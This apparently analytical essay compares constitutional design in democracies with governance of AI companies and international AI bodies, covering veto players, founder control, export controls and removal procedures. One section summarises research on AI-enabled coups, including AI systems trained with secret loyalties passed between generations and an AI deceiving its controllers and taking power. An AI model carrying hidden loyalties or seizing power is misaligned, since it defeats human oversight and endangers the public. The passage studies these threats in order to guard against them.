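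Coglianese, in *Legitimacy and Corporate Governance*, observes that companies have been moving towards the forms of public government. He accepts that this may build trust, but warns that it may harm other values. Speed is probably one of them, since a company that divides power needs more people to agree before it can correct a mistake.

A more basic objection is that Benz and Frey mostly argue by analogy. Researchers have tested a related reform, separating the chair from the chief executive, and found no reliable benefit when they compared companies that do this with companies that do not. Companies also face pressures that governments do not, because unhappy customers can buy elsewhere and unhappy shareholders can sell. These pressures protect customers and shareholders, but someone harmed by a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may be neither. The case for constitutional checks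 is therefore stronger for an AI company than for most firms.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Employees can leave a badly governed company more easily than citizens can leave a badly governed country. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to resign, and he returned within days. Large investors and researchers who are hard to replace therefore have informal influence beyond what a company's charter gives them, and the public does not.

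A company also has no army, the threat behind many of the breakdowns that Linz and Cheibub studied. The losing side in a boardroom dispute can sue, resign or sell its shares. The survival record of parliamentary democracies is therefore almost no evidence of how long a company's governance will last.

Companies are subject to courts and governments, so when two authorities inside a company both claim the final say, someone outside can settle the dispute, at least as far as the law is clear. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are both incorporated in Delaware, where a specialist court can rule on who validly holds a board seat. A country's president and legislature may have no outside authority to settle their disputes.

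Governments can also overrule a company's leaders directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign person, even one of its own employees, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

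The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate. In late June the commerce department allowed a release to selected partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

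The order did not come from Anthropic's board, trust or shareholders, and none of them could have voted it down. The government acted as a veto player, meaning someone whose agreement a decision needs, but it left the chief executive in place and did not take over the power to dismiss. In this respect a company is more like an American city than a country, because states can override cities. Michigan did so in 2013 when it put an emergency manager in charge of Detroit.

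An outside government may not be a careful or impartial referee. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export-control law unprecedented and described open legal questions about it. Anthropic complied before negotiating, so the order took effect long before any court could have settled those questions.

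International agencies differ because their members are sovereign and can leave. North Korea left the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1994 during a dispute over inspections. If most members of an AI agency dismissed a director-general whom the United States or China supported, the outvoted country could leave, and the agency would lose its funding and any authority over its AI companies. A party that loses a confidence vote in parliament cannot take its voters out of the country. Dismissal by majority vote is therefore riskier in an agency that depends on a few powerful members.

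A country has one government at a time, while several AI companies compete. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, customers could turn to its rivals. A company can lose customers because it is badly run, but also because it is cautious. A national constitution binds every party in the country, but a company's charter binds only that company, so if a trust delays a risky release, a competitor without a trust may gain the customers and launch something similar.

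### Which lessons carry over

The ratings below are judgments based on this evidence. Nobody has tested these lessons on AI institutions directly.

| Lesson | AI companies | International AI bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers who can dismiss the head at will reduce the risk of abuse | Moderate confidence, from the city evidence on corruption; low where the head controls the directors | Low confidence, because outvoted states can leave |
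| Requiring two bodies to approve an action means fewer actions go ahead | Fairly high confidence | Fairly high confidence |
| Staggered terms slow a takeover of the overseeing body | High confidence | Fairly high confidence, where members elect the board |
| Separating the chair from the executive head improves performance | No consistent support on profit; untested on safety | Untested |
| Parliamentary systems last longer and grow faster | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |

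## Do all-or-nothing stakes make an institution more dangerous?

Linz argued against presidential government partly because winner-take-all contests are dangerous. That argument may apply to AI institutions even though the survival figures do not, because a company or an international agency can also have all-or-nothing stakes.

### Why losers accept defeat

Ruling parties lose elections and leave office peacefully less often than people in old democracies tend to assume. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never changed their ruling party through an election, according to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014).

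*Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, explains why losers might accept defeat by imagining a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The coin has no moral authority, and the losers would gain in the short run by rebelling. They may still obey, because they expect to win some of the later tosses and because fighting is destructive. The winners face a similar choice when the next toss is due.

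A simplified version of his reasoning is that a loser accepts defeat if

d × p × V ≥ q × V − c

Here V is the value of the prize, p is the loser's chance of winning it next time, and d is the weight the loser gives to the future, where 1 means a prize next time is as good as a prize now. q is the chance that a revolt succeeds, and c is the harm the loser suffers by revolting. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of fighting.

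Some invented numbers show how the condition works. In every row of the table, d is 0.9, q is 0.5 and c is 15.

| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of revolt | What the loser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, p = 0.45 | 40.5 | 35 | Accepts |
| V = 100, p = 0.1 | 9 | 35 | Revolts |
| V = 200, p = 0.45 | 81 | 85 | Revolts |
| V = 100, p = 0.1, and the loser keeps posts worth 30 | 39 | 35 | Accepts |

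The first two rows differ only in the loser's prospects. The third shows that a bigger prize can make even a loser with good prospects revolt. This happens because a larger V raises the value of both waiting and fighting, while the damage from fighting stays the same. At p = 0.45 the loser accepts defeat if the prize is no more than about 158 and fights if it is larger. If waiting offered better odds than fighting, the size of the prize would make no difference. In the last row the loser has poor prospects but accepts defeat because it keeps something now.

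Nobody can measure these quantities in a real dispute. The condition also leaves out any sense of duty to respect the result, which Przeworski omits on purpose because he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people obey the outcome. It also treats p as a fact, when p is a belief that other people's conduct can change. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes how one party's attempt to overturn an election may convince its rivals that they would never get a fair chance again once it held power. The rivals then have less reason to follow the rules themselves, which confirms the first party's suspicions.

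Przeworski also thinks that both sides learn something about q from voting. When most people are about equally able to fight, the vote count roughly predicts who would win a war, so the loser can see that a revolt would probably fail. He adds that votes no longer predict the winner once fighting becomes a job for professionals with special equipment.

### Linz against Horowitz

Linz's critics agreed that all-or-nothing stakes are dangerous but disputed that they occur mainly in presidential systems. Horowitz (1990), in *Comparing Democratic Systems*, argued that Linz was really objecting to winner-take-all elections, and that British-style parliaments, where the leading candidate wins each district, can produce the same result. His main example was Nigeria, whose first republic was parliamentary. Parties from the north won control of the government and shut out much of the south, and military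 coups and a civil war followed. The second republic had a president, and candidates needed at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states to win, so they had to seek support outside their own regions.

Linz replied that one party does not usually win a majority in parliament, especially under proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. He gave the example of Roh Tae Woo, who became president of South Korea in 1987 with 36.6 percent of the vote while his two main opponents split 55 percent. Adolfo Suárez's party won Spain's 1977 election with almost the same share, 34.7 percent, but it had no majority in parliament and had to bargain with other parties. Linz also pointed out that Nigeria's presidential system had twice given the whole executive to a party with minority support, and he blamed that system for encouraging massive fraud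 in the 1983 election.

He also argued that a dominant prime minister is still easier to remove than a president. If Margaret Thatcher became a liability, her own members of parliament could replace her, and they did in November 1990, within weeks of his article. But her successor came from the same party, and Labour remained out of power. Easier removal therefore helps a party get rid of a failing leader but does little for the losers of the election.

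In a 1997 critique of Linz, Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart went further than Horowitz. They argued that presidential systems are often less winner-take-all than British-style ones, because a party that loses the presidency can still win the legislature. Allende, for example, faced a Congress that his opponents controlled. In Britain a disciplined majority party controls both the executive and the legislature. Labour won 34 percent of the vote in 2024 and 63 percent of the seats, enough to pass almost any law it liked.

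Linz partly agreed, writing that the "all" a president wins may not include much effective power. But he thought this was dangerous too, because presidents who cannot deliver what they promised tend to turn to emergency powers.

Mainwaring and Shugart make the stronger argument about how much the winner gets. Whether a system is all-or-nothing depends mostly on how votes turn into seats, whether the losers can win some other office and who gets the posts, none of which is determined by whether the system is presidential or parliamentary. Przeworski's figures partly support this view. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed more often than every five years but less often than every two. He also found presidential democracies less stable whatever the distribution of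 seats, but that was before Cheibub allowed for past military rule. Przeworski suspected that the cause was the advantage of being in office, because presidents who were allowed to run again won two times out of three. Term limits deal with that advantage by forcing presidents out whether or not they are popular.

### Does sharing power work better?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from Arend Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy*, which places 36 countries on a scale between two models. In the majoritarian, or Westminster, model, a bare majority governs alone. In the consensus model, coalitions and proportional representation spread power among as many parties as possible. Switzerland is close to a pure consensus model because its four largest parties share the seven seats on the Federal Council.

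Defenders of majority rule had generally accepted that coalitions represent people better, but claimed that one-party governments manage the economy better. Lijphart found no support for the economic claim. Consensus democracies did about as well on growth and somewhat better on inflation. They also had higher turnout, more women in parliament and less inequality. In the 2012 edition of the book, he also reported less political violence in consensus democracies.

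Lijphart included only countries that had been continuously democratic since at least 1977, so his results cannot show whether sharing power would have saved a democracy that collapsed. Consensus democracies are also mostly rich northern European countries with long habits of compromise, which may be why they share power. The evidence does show that stable countries can share power without doing worse economically.

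### If the prize is control of the leading AI

The winner of an ordinary election holds office for a few years, constrained by laws, courts and civil servants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that control of sufficiently advanced AI could bring far more power, because a small group, or even one person, could use it to take over a country, including an established democracy.

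Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and employees can go to the press. AI that does their jobs would remove this check, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which it could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could insist that military robots and government AI systems obey the leader's orders first. An army in a hurry to keep up with a rival might agree.
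- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems train the next generation to serve the head covertly. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until one of them ran military equipment.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

They estimate that by 2030 the biggest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if the system needs no more computation than a human brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

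Davidson and colleagues do not use the condition for accepting defeat, but their argument would change every term in it except the weight on the future. The prize grows, perhaps to control of the world if one country's AI is far enough ahead. The loser's chance of winning next time falls towards zero, because the new rulers could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Anyone who already controls the AI systems is more likely to succeed in a coup and loses less by attempting one. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, and the loser has a 1 percent chance of getting it back. With d and c as before, accepting defeat is worth 9, while a revolt with only a 10 percent chance of success is worth 85.

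This applies to a leader who is about to lose office while holding such systems, and to a rival, in another company or government, who expects to fall behind permanently and may break the rules while there is still time. The rival could act on a false belief, so exaggerating the prize is itself dangerous.

The argument faces serious objections. All three routes need AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, and the first two also need armies and governments to hand over important work to it. AI has improved quickly since then, so the objection about capability is weaker than it was. But no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI, and voters and officers would see it happening.

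Competition is probably a stronger objection. Several companies have models of similar strength, so a plotter with one company's AI would face opponents who have another's. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher if a single project leads the field. They expect AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a large one, but no one knows whether the lead would grow enough to leave competitors helpless.

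A company also has no army, and a government can force its models offline, as the June order against Anthropic showed. This makes a coup by a chief executive harder to imagine, but not a coup by a president, which Davidson and colleagues consider just as worrying. Moving control of AI from companies to the state would change who is likely to attempt a coup. For the same reason, a single international project would need careful voting rules, especially if one country held a majority, as the United States would under one proposal.

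The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. Secret loyalties were crude and easy to detect in 2025, and a system trained to deceive everybody else might deceive them too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power through AI probably cannot use other people to keep it in check, which makes it easy for the AI to take power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one who went ahead would make things worse for everyone.

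Finally, Davidson and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism for AI-enabled coups, but they don't estimate how likely one is or say how many leaders would want to seize power. Coups in rich democracies have been extremely rare, and there is no record of AI-enabled ones from which to estimate a probability. A plausible mechanism is still a good reason to take precautions that require little effort, such as testing models for hidden loyalties.

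Several of the precautions Davidson and colleagues recommend would make the prize smaller. They want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But a model that can design weapons is more likely to leak or be misused if more people have it. They also admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power.

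### Founders who cannot be outvoted

At some AI companies, one person has already won control. SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June before its initial public offering, sets out terms under which the public's Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. After the offering, Musk would have about 82.4 percent of the votes, although he owns about 42 percent of the equity, according to Fortune (2026).

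Class B holders, voting separately, also elect 51 percent of the directors. So Musk would still choose a majority of the board even if he lost his majority of the total vote, as long as he held most of the Class B shares. He is chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* quotes a term under which he can be removed from the first two jobs only "by the vote of Class B holders", a vote he controls.

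Meta reaches a similar result in a different way. Its *Proxy Statement* (2026) includes an estimate by dissatisfied shareholders that Zuckerberg has 61 percent of the votes and roughly 13 percent of the economic interest.

| | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's share of the votes | About 82% | About 61% |
| Founder's economic stake | About 42% | About 13% |
| Who can dismiss the founder as chief executive? | Only Class B holders, so in effect Musk | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
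| Independent directors | SpaceX plans to use an exemption from the rule requiring a majority | Everyone except Zuckerberg, according to the board |
| End date for supervoting shares | None | None |

Musk's position is even more secure than Zuckerberg's. He is like a president who picks most of Congress and alone decides whether he is removed from office. In an emergency, Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, and he would then have to use his votes to replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. The members of the independent safety committee that he promised at the White House would therefore depend on him for their seats and could not threaten his job.

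Outside shareholders can do very little about this. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares as present. The Class B shares, nearly all of which Zuckerberg owns, therefore carried 66 percent of the votes. One proposal, whose text appears in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. It could not have passed without his support. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that it failed along with the other outside proposals. Its supporters estimate that similar proposals in earlier years won a majority of independent shareholders' votes.

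### Is founder control good for anything?

Meta's board argues that supervoting shares let managers think about the long term, and that studies have found no harm to performance. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that support the claim about performance. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

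Selection bias could explain much of the difference in returns, because only a founder with an exceptionally promising company can demand supervoting shares and still find buyers. Three years is also a short time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with two classes of shares started out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that the advantage faded as they aged. An earlier study by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that company value rose with insiders' economic stake and fell with their voting power. That suggests the main concern is the gap between insiders' voting power and their economic stake, which is widest at Meta.

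Another argument for founder control in AI is that a founder whom investors cannot remove can delay a profitable model because it seems unsafe, and nobody can punish them for it. Anthropic's founders, who hold a single share with 50.1 percent of most votes, could use their control this way. But the same security protects a founder who releases a dangerous model over everyone's objections, and the shares do not make the first kind of founder more likely than the second. SpaceX's case is more complicated because, according to its filing, Musk does not work for the company full-time and its charter leaves him free to compete with it.

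The condition for accepting defeat helps to explain why founder control causes so little open conflict. An outside investor in Meta has no chance of winning the next vote, which in a country would be a reason to revolt. But the investor chose to buy the shares and can sell them at any time. Companies with all-or-nothing control are therefore quite stable, and the danger is that nobody inside can correct a serious mistake.

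A common compromise is a sunset, a date on which supervoting shares become ordinary ones. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors to Musk and his board, asked SpaceX for a single class of shares or at least a sunset. The Council, which represents pension funds and other large investors, favours a limit of seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to extend it. A seven-year limit starting in 2026 would leave Musk in control until 2033. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one company could run a million or more expert AI workers in 2030, three years earlier.

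## When does separated power cause deadlock, and who gains from it?

At SpaceX, Musk can take almost any decision alone. The usual remedy is to require someone else's consent, though critics usually object that people who must all agree may do nothing. The political scientist George Tsebelis worked out when requiring consent leads to deadlock.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares countries by counting their veto players instead of sorting them into presidential and parliamentary. A British government with a majority is a single veto player. A parliamentary coalition of three parties normally has three, and so does the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. By this measure, policy can be as hard to change in a parliamentary country as in a presidential one.

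### How vetoes shrink the choices

Each veto player accepts only proposals they prefer to the current policy. Only proposals that every veto player accepts can replace that policy, and Tsebelis calls this set of proposals the winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but cannot enlarge it, because each proposal still needs everyone else's consent.

Suppose a company is deciding how many weeks outsiders get to test a model before its release. The chief executive wants 2 weeks, the board 5 and the trust 10, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. If the current rule is 12 weeks, the trust will accept anything from 8 to 12, because every number in that range is at least as close to 10 as 12 is.

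| Who must agree | What can replace a 12-week rule | What can replace a 6-week rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Anything under 12 weeks | Anything under 6 weeks |
| Chief executive and board | Anything under 12 weeks | Between 4 and 6 weeks |
| Chief executive and trust | Between 8 and 12 weeks | Nothing |
| All three | Between 8 and 12 weeks | Nothing |

The 6-week rule is stuck because it lies between what the chief executive wants and what the trust wants, so any change makes one of them worse off. All three parties think 12 weeks is too long, so the vetoes only limit how much a 12-week rule is shortened. Adding vetoes can cause deadlock only when people disagree about the direction of change.

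The last two rows are identical because the board's ideal lies between the other two. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player absorbed. He gives the example of François Mitterrand, a Socialist president of France who faced a right-wing majority in parliament. Mitterrand refused to sign the government's decrees, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the majority's own side would have signed, so requiring the signature would not have constrained the majority. In the same way, a trust whose members think like the directors adds no real check on them.

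The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. Under the 12-week rule, a chief executive who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose slightly more than 8 weeks, and the trust will accept. If the trust makes the offer, it gets the 10 weeks it wants. Tsebelis concludes that presidential systems favour the legislature, because Congress drafts the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. Cheibub and Limongi object that the United States is unusual, since most presidents can introduce bills and some can legislate by decree. At an AI company the managers write most of the proposals, so a trust that can only veto them has less influence than it may appear to have.

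A unanimity rule gives every member of a body a veto. European governments worked that way in practice until 1987, when the Single European Act let a large majority decide. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Tsebelis attributes this to the new voting rule, although the governments had also agreed on the goal. Absences can make a voting rule stricter. If a rule requires a majority of all members and a third are absent, more than three quarters of those present must vote yes. An AI agency with a high voting threshold would therefore have to monitor attendance.

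### How often governments get stuck

The standard comparison of coalitions and lawmaking under the two systems is a 2004 article by José Antonio Cheibub, Adam Przeworski and Sebastian Saiegh. Saiegh later extended the evidence to 52 countries between 1946 and 2012. His *Policy differences among parliamentary and presidential systems* reports the share of the government's own bills that the legislature passed. Prime ministers got about 83 percent of theirs through, with or without a majority. Presidents got fewer through but still most of them, 67.5 percent when they had a majority and 62.6 percent when they did not.

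This measure leaves out bills that a government never introduced because it expected to lose. Prime ministers have more reason to be careful, since they can lose their jobs over a defeat, and this caution could inflate their score. Saiegh found no significant difference in the number of bills introduced, about 131 a year for prime ministers and 109 for presidents, but he could not compare what was in them. The measure also counts a minor technical bill the same as a national budget.

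Presidents often form coalitions too. Cheibub and Limongi, using an early version of the 2004 work, report that when no party has a majority, parties share cabinet posts 74 percent of the time under prime ministers and 51 percent of the time under presidents. When the largest party holds less than a third of the seats, those figures rise to 96 and 76 percent.

According to Cheibub's *Divided Government, Deadlock and the Survival of Presidents and Presidential Regimes* (1999), deadlock is possible only when the opposition can pass a bill that the president will veto but lacks the votes to override the veto. In a single chamber that needs two thirds to override, this means the president's party must hold between a third and a half of the seats. With fewer, it cannot stop an override, and with more, it controls what passes. Cheibub estimated that these conditions existed in 25 to 31 percent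 of the years between 1946 and 1996, and the estimate from a later version of the data was 33.5 percent. Deadlock was possible in those years, but nobody counted how often it happened.

Like Linz, Tsebelis expected deadlock to bring down presidential democracies. The data do not support this. The later figures, from Cheibub and Limongi, show slightly more breakdowns in years when deadlock was possible. Cheibub's 1999 figures show the opposite, with a breakdown in one of every 28 years under deadlock conditions and one of every 23 otherwise. The difference is small and changes direction between two versions of the same data, so it is probably noise. Cheibub also found no significant effect after allowing for income, the number of parties and the electoral system. There were only a few dozen breakdowns, so a modest effect could still exist.

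Informal vetoes make this harder to measure. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passes about as many important laws when one party controls both Congress and the presidency as when control is divided. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. The minority party nearly always has that many, so it has a veto whoever is president.

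### Deadlock favours the default

When veto players cannot agree, the default outcome takes effect. If the US Congress and the president do not agree on spending, many federal agencies close, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. A president who finds no coalition partners keeps all the cabinet posts, while a prime minister who finds none may face an early election. A veto player who likes the default can get it by refusing to agree. Tsebelis declines to call deadlock good or bad, because that depends on whether one likes the current policy.

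For an AI institution, the most important default is whether a finished model is released or held back when its overseers disagree. Suppose that an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee each judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must agree to a halt, a needed halt happens only when all three are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, so 49 percent of needed halts fail. If any one of them can order a halt, a needed halt fails only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But a safe model is then released only if all three judge it correctly, so 49 percent of safe releases are blocked. OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, is closer to the second arrangement.

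A two-out-of-three rule gets 10.4 percent of each kind of case wrong. To choose between these rules, a designer has to estimate how many models are dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The next table assumes that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous.

| Rule for a halt | Dangerous models released, per 100 models | Safe models blocked, per 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 2.4 | 0.8 |
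| Two of three must agree | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Any one can halt | 0.04 | 46.4 |

Moving from the second rule to the third prevents about half a dangerous release and blocks about 36 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 76 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but is unlikely for one that sometimes writes faulty code. A blocked model can also go back for more tests, so blocking it may delay its release by only a few weeks.

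The three bodies' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The bodies may share members, or all rely on the same test results from the company. Two bodies that always reach the same verdict count as one, much like Tsebelis's absorbed player. The next table shows what happens if the bodies' mistakes overlap but each body is still right 80 percent of the time.

| | All independent | Two always agree | All three always agree |
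|---|---|---|---|
| Needed halts that fail if all must agree | 49% | 36% | 20% |
| Needed halts that fail if any one can halt | 0.8% | 4% | 20% |
| Safe releases blocked if any one can halt | 49% | 36% | 20% |

Overlap between the bodies makes a unanimous halt easier to reach, but it removes most of the protection that a company gets from letting any one body stop a release. If all three bodies always agree, that rule protects the company no better than relying on one of them. Sharing information can, however, make each body more accurate, for example when an auditor points out a flaw that the internal team missed. A sensible compromise is for the bodies to share the raw evidence but reach their verdicts separately.

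The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how well such bodies judge. Their mistakes may also lean toward approval, since an auditor who wants the company's business next year is more likely to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one.

### The WTO's empty appeals court

The calculation assumes that all the seats are filled, but at the World Trade Organization (WTO), a single member can keep seats empty.

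When one country accuses another of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a panel hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. From 2017 the United States refused to let the WTO start choosing replacements as members' terms ended. In December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and a year later there were none, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a note by Japan's trade ministry.

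One country could do this because the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* requires members to decide by consensus, so a single country that attends the meeting and objects can block a decision. By the prevailing reading, this includes appointments. But the *Understanding* reverses the rule for setting up a panel. At the second meeting where a country asks for one, the panel goes ahead unless everybody, including that country, agrees not to have it.

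Both rules were in use on 24 November 2026. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs and the United States objected, but it cannot block a second request. At the same meeting Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the organisation start filling vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States blocked that too, and could keep doing so indefinitely.

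The default favours whichever country has lost before a panel. The panel's ruling does not bind anyone while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court with no members stays pending indefinitely. By early 2022, 21 disputes were waiting there. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026), an article for an advocacy group's news service, reports that in February the United States appealed there against a ruling in China's favour on American clean-energy tax credits.

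Other governments also benefit. The European Union wants the court restored, but in late 2025 both it and Indonesia appealed a ruling on steel duties to the empty court. The European Union had asked Indonesia to join an interim arrangement under which members send appeals to arbitrators. Indonesia had not joined, and *Appeals After the Appellate Body* explains that the arrangement covers a dispute only if both sides belong to it.

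The United States justifies the block by saying that the Appellate Body created obligations that members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also fears that members would lose interest in reform if the court reopened first. Murrill notes in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* that Joe Biden's administration kept the block, so it is not just one president's policy. Although the United States could not win the argument by a vote, it has got much of what it wanted by keeping seats on the Appellate Body empty.

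If an AI agency appointed its inspectors by consensus, a state under investigation could likewise block appointments until the agency had no inspectors left. The effect on AI releases would again depend on the default. No model could be released if each one needed the agency's approval, but if the agency's job were to halt dangerous models, companies could release them without any official objection.

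### Breaking a deadlock

Under the WTO's rules, vacancies on the Appellate Body "shall be filled as they arise", as Steptoe's *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision Making* points out. But the rules don't name anyone to fill them if the members disagree. For panels, either side can ask the Director-General to choose the panelists if the two sides have not agreed after 20 days. A similar **tie-break** for the Appellate Body would have kept it open. But any tie-break, including the one on Anthropic's board, gives extra power to whoever holds it, and a side that expects to win the tie-break has little reason to compromise. WTO members also choose the Director-General by consensus, so a determined objector could block that appointment instead.

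Some countries with both a president and a prime minister let a constitutional court or a referendum settle disagreements over bills. This was the case in about 43 percent of the years that Cheibub classed as mixed systems. It keeps the decision out of the rivals' hands, but a court case or a vote may take longer than an AI company is willing to delay a release.

Time limits work only if the rules specify what happens when time runs out. If a company may release a model after 30 days without an answer, it gains by sending its overseers incomplete documents on day 29. If silence means refusal, overseers can block a model without giving a reason. Treating silence as refusal is safer for very dangerous models, and requiring overseers to publish their reasons would reduce the abuse.

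An **automatic provisional budget** keeps an organisation running while its funders argue. In Britain, Cheibub and Limongi note, a provisional resolution brings the government's budget into effect on the day it is presented, though parliament may take months to pass it. This suits a country where the government nearly always wins the vote, but in a divided organisation it would let the executive start spending before it had bargained over the budget. An AI agency could instead carry on with last year's budget, so that one large member could not close it by refusing to vote. However, members would lose their main means of putting pressure on a badly run agency, and the rule could not make them pay their contributions.

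Caretaker rules let people stay on until someone replaces them. The WTO's Appellate Body had a narrow version, which let members finish appeals they were already hearing when their terms ended. Stewart (2020), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, records that departing members completed several appeals this way, the last of them in June 2020. But the rule did not cover new cases, and it depended on members' willingness to stay. According to the Lowy Institute, one of the two members whose terms ended in December 2019 had said he would not. The United States had also objected to former members deciding cases. That objection had some merit, because a caretaker who can stay indefinitely no longer depends on those who make appointments. A broader rule would have kept the Appellate Body working, but anyone who liked the existing judges could then have kept them in office by blocking their successors.

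Emergency powers that expire let one person act at once but require others to confirm the decision later. The head of an AI agency might be able to halt a training run for 14 days, after which the halt would lapse unless the board voted to extend it. If the board deadlocked, the normal rules would return. The danger is that the person who holds the power can keep renewing it without approval. Brazil's 1988 constitution gave presidential decrees 30 days to win the approval of Congress, but presidents simply reissued them, some for years, until an amendment in 2001 restricted the practice.

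Letting a decree expire does not always restore the old position. Cheibub and Limongi note that once a decree has been in force, going back may be unattractive or impossible, even for a majority that preferred things as they were before it. A company can restart a halted training run, although it will have lost time and money. But if it uses an emergency power to publish a model's weights, people will already have copied them by the time the board votes.

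## Which ways of removing a leader work?

Overseers can restrain a leader with a veto, but if the leader is the problem, they need a way to replace that person. Democracies mostly use one of three procedures: an ordinary vote of no confidence, a constructive vote of no confidence, or impeachment.

### The three procedures

The details differ between countries, so the table follows one country for each procedure.

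| | Ordinary vote (Britain) | Constructive vote (Germany) | Impeachment (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | Usually the leader of the opposition | A quarter of the members of parliament | A majority of the members of the National Assembly |
| On what grounds? | None needed | None needed | Breaking the constitution or the law in office |
| What majority? | More than half of the votes cast | More than half of all members, for a named successor | Two thirds of all members |
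| Who confirms it? | Nobody | Nobody; the federal president must appoint the winner | The Constitutional Court, by at least six votes |
| Who governs next? | The defeated prime minister, until a successor or an election | The successor, at once | The prime minister, until an election within 60 days |

Britain's House of Commons last brought down a government by a vote of no confidence on 28 March 1979, when James Callaghan lost by 311 votes to 310. He called an election, stayed in office during the campaign and lost to Margaret Thatcher. The Scottish nationalists and Conservatives who voted against him did not have to agree on who should replace him.

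West Germany's 1949 constitution was designed to prevent parties from uniting to bring down a government when they could not agree on a replacement. In the Weimar Republic, Communists and Nazis could vote together against governments that they would never have replaced together. So the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, can dismiss a chancellor only by electing another one, at least 48 hours after someone proposes it. A chancellor whom most members oppose will stay in office if the opponents cannot agree on a candidate.

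Impeachment cuts short a fixed term that the leader has a right to finish, so a second body often has to judge the case as well.

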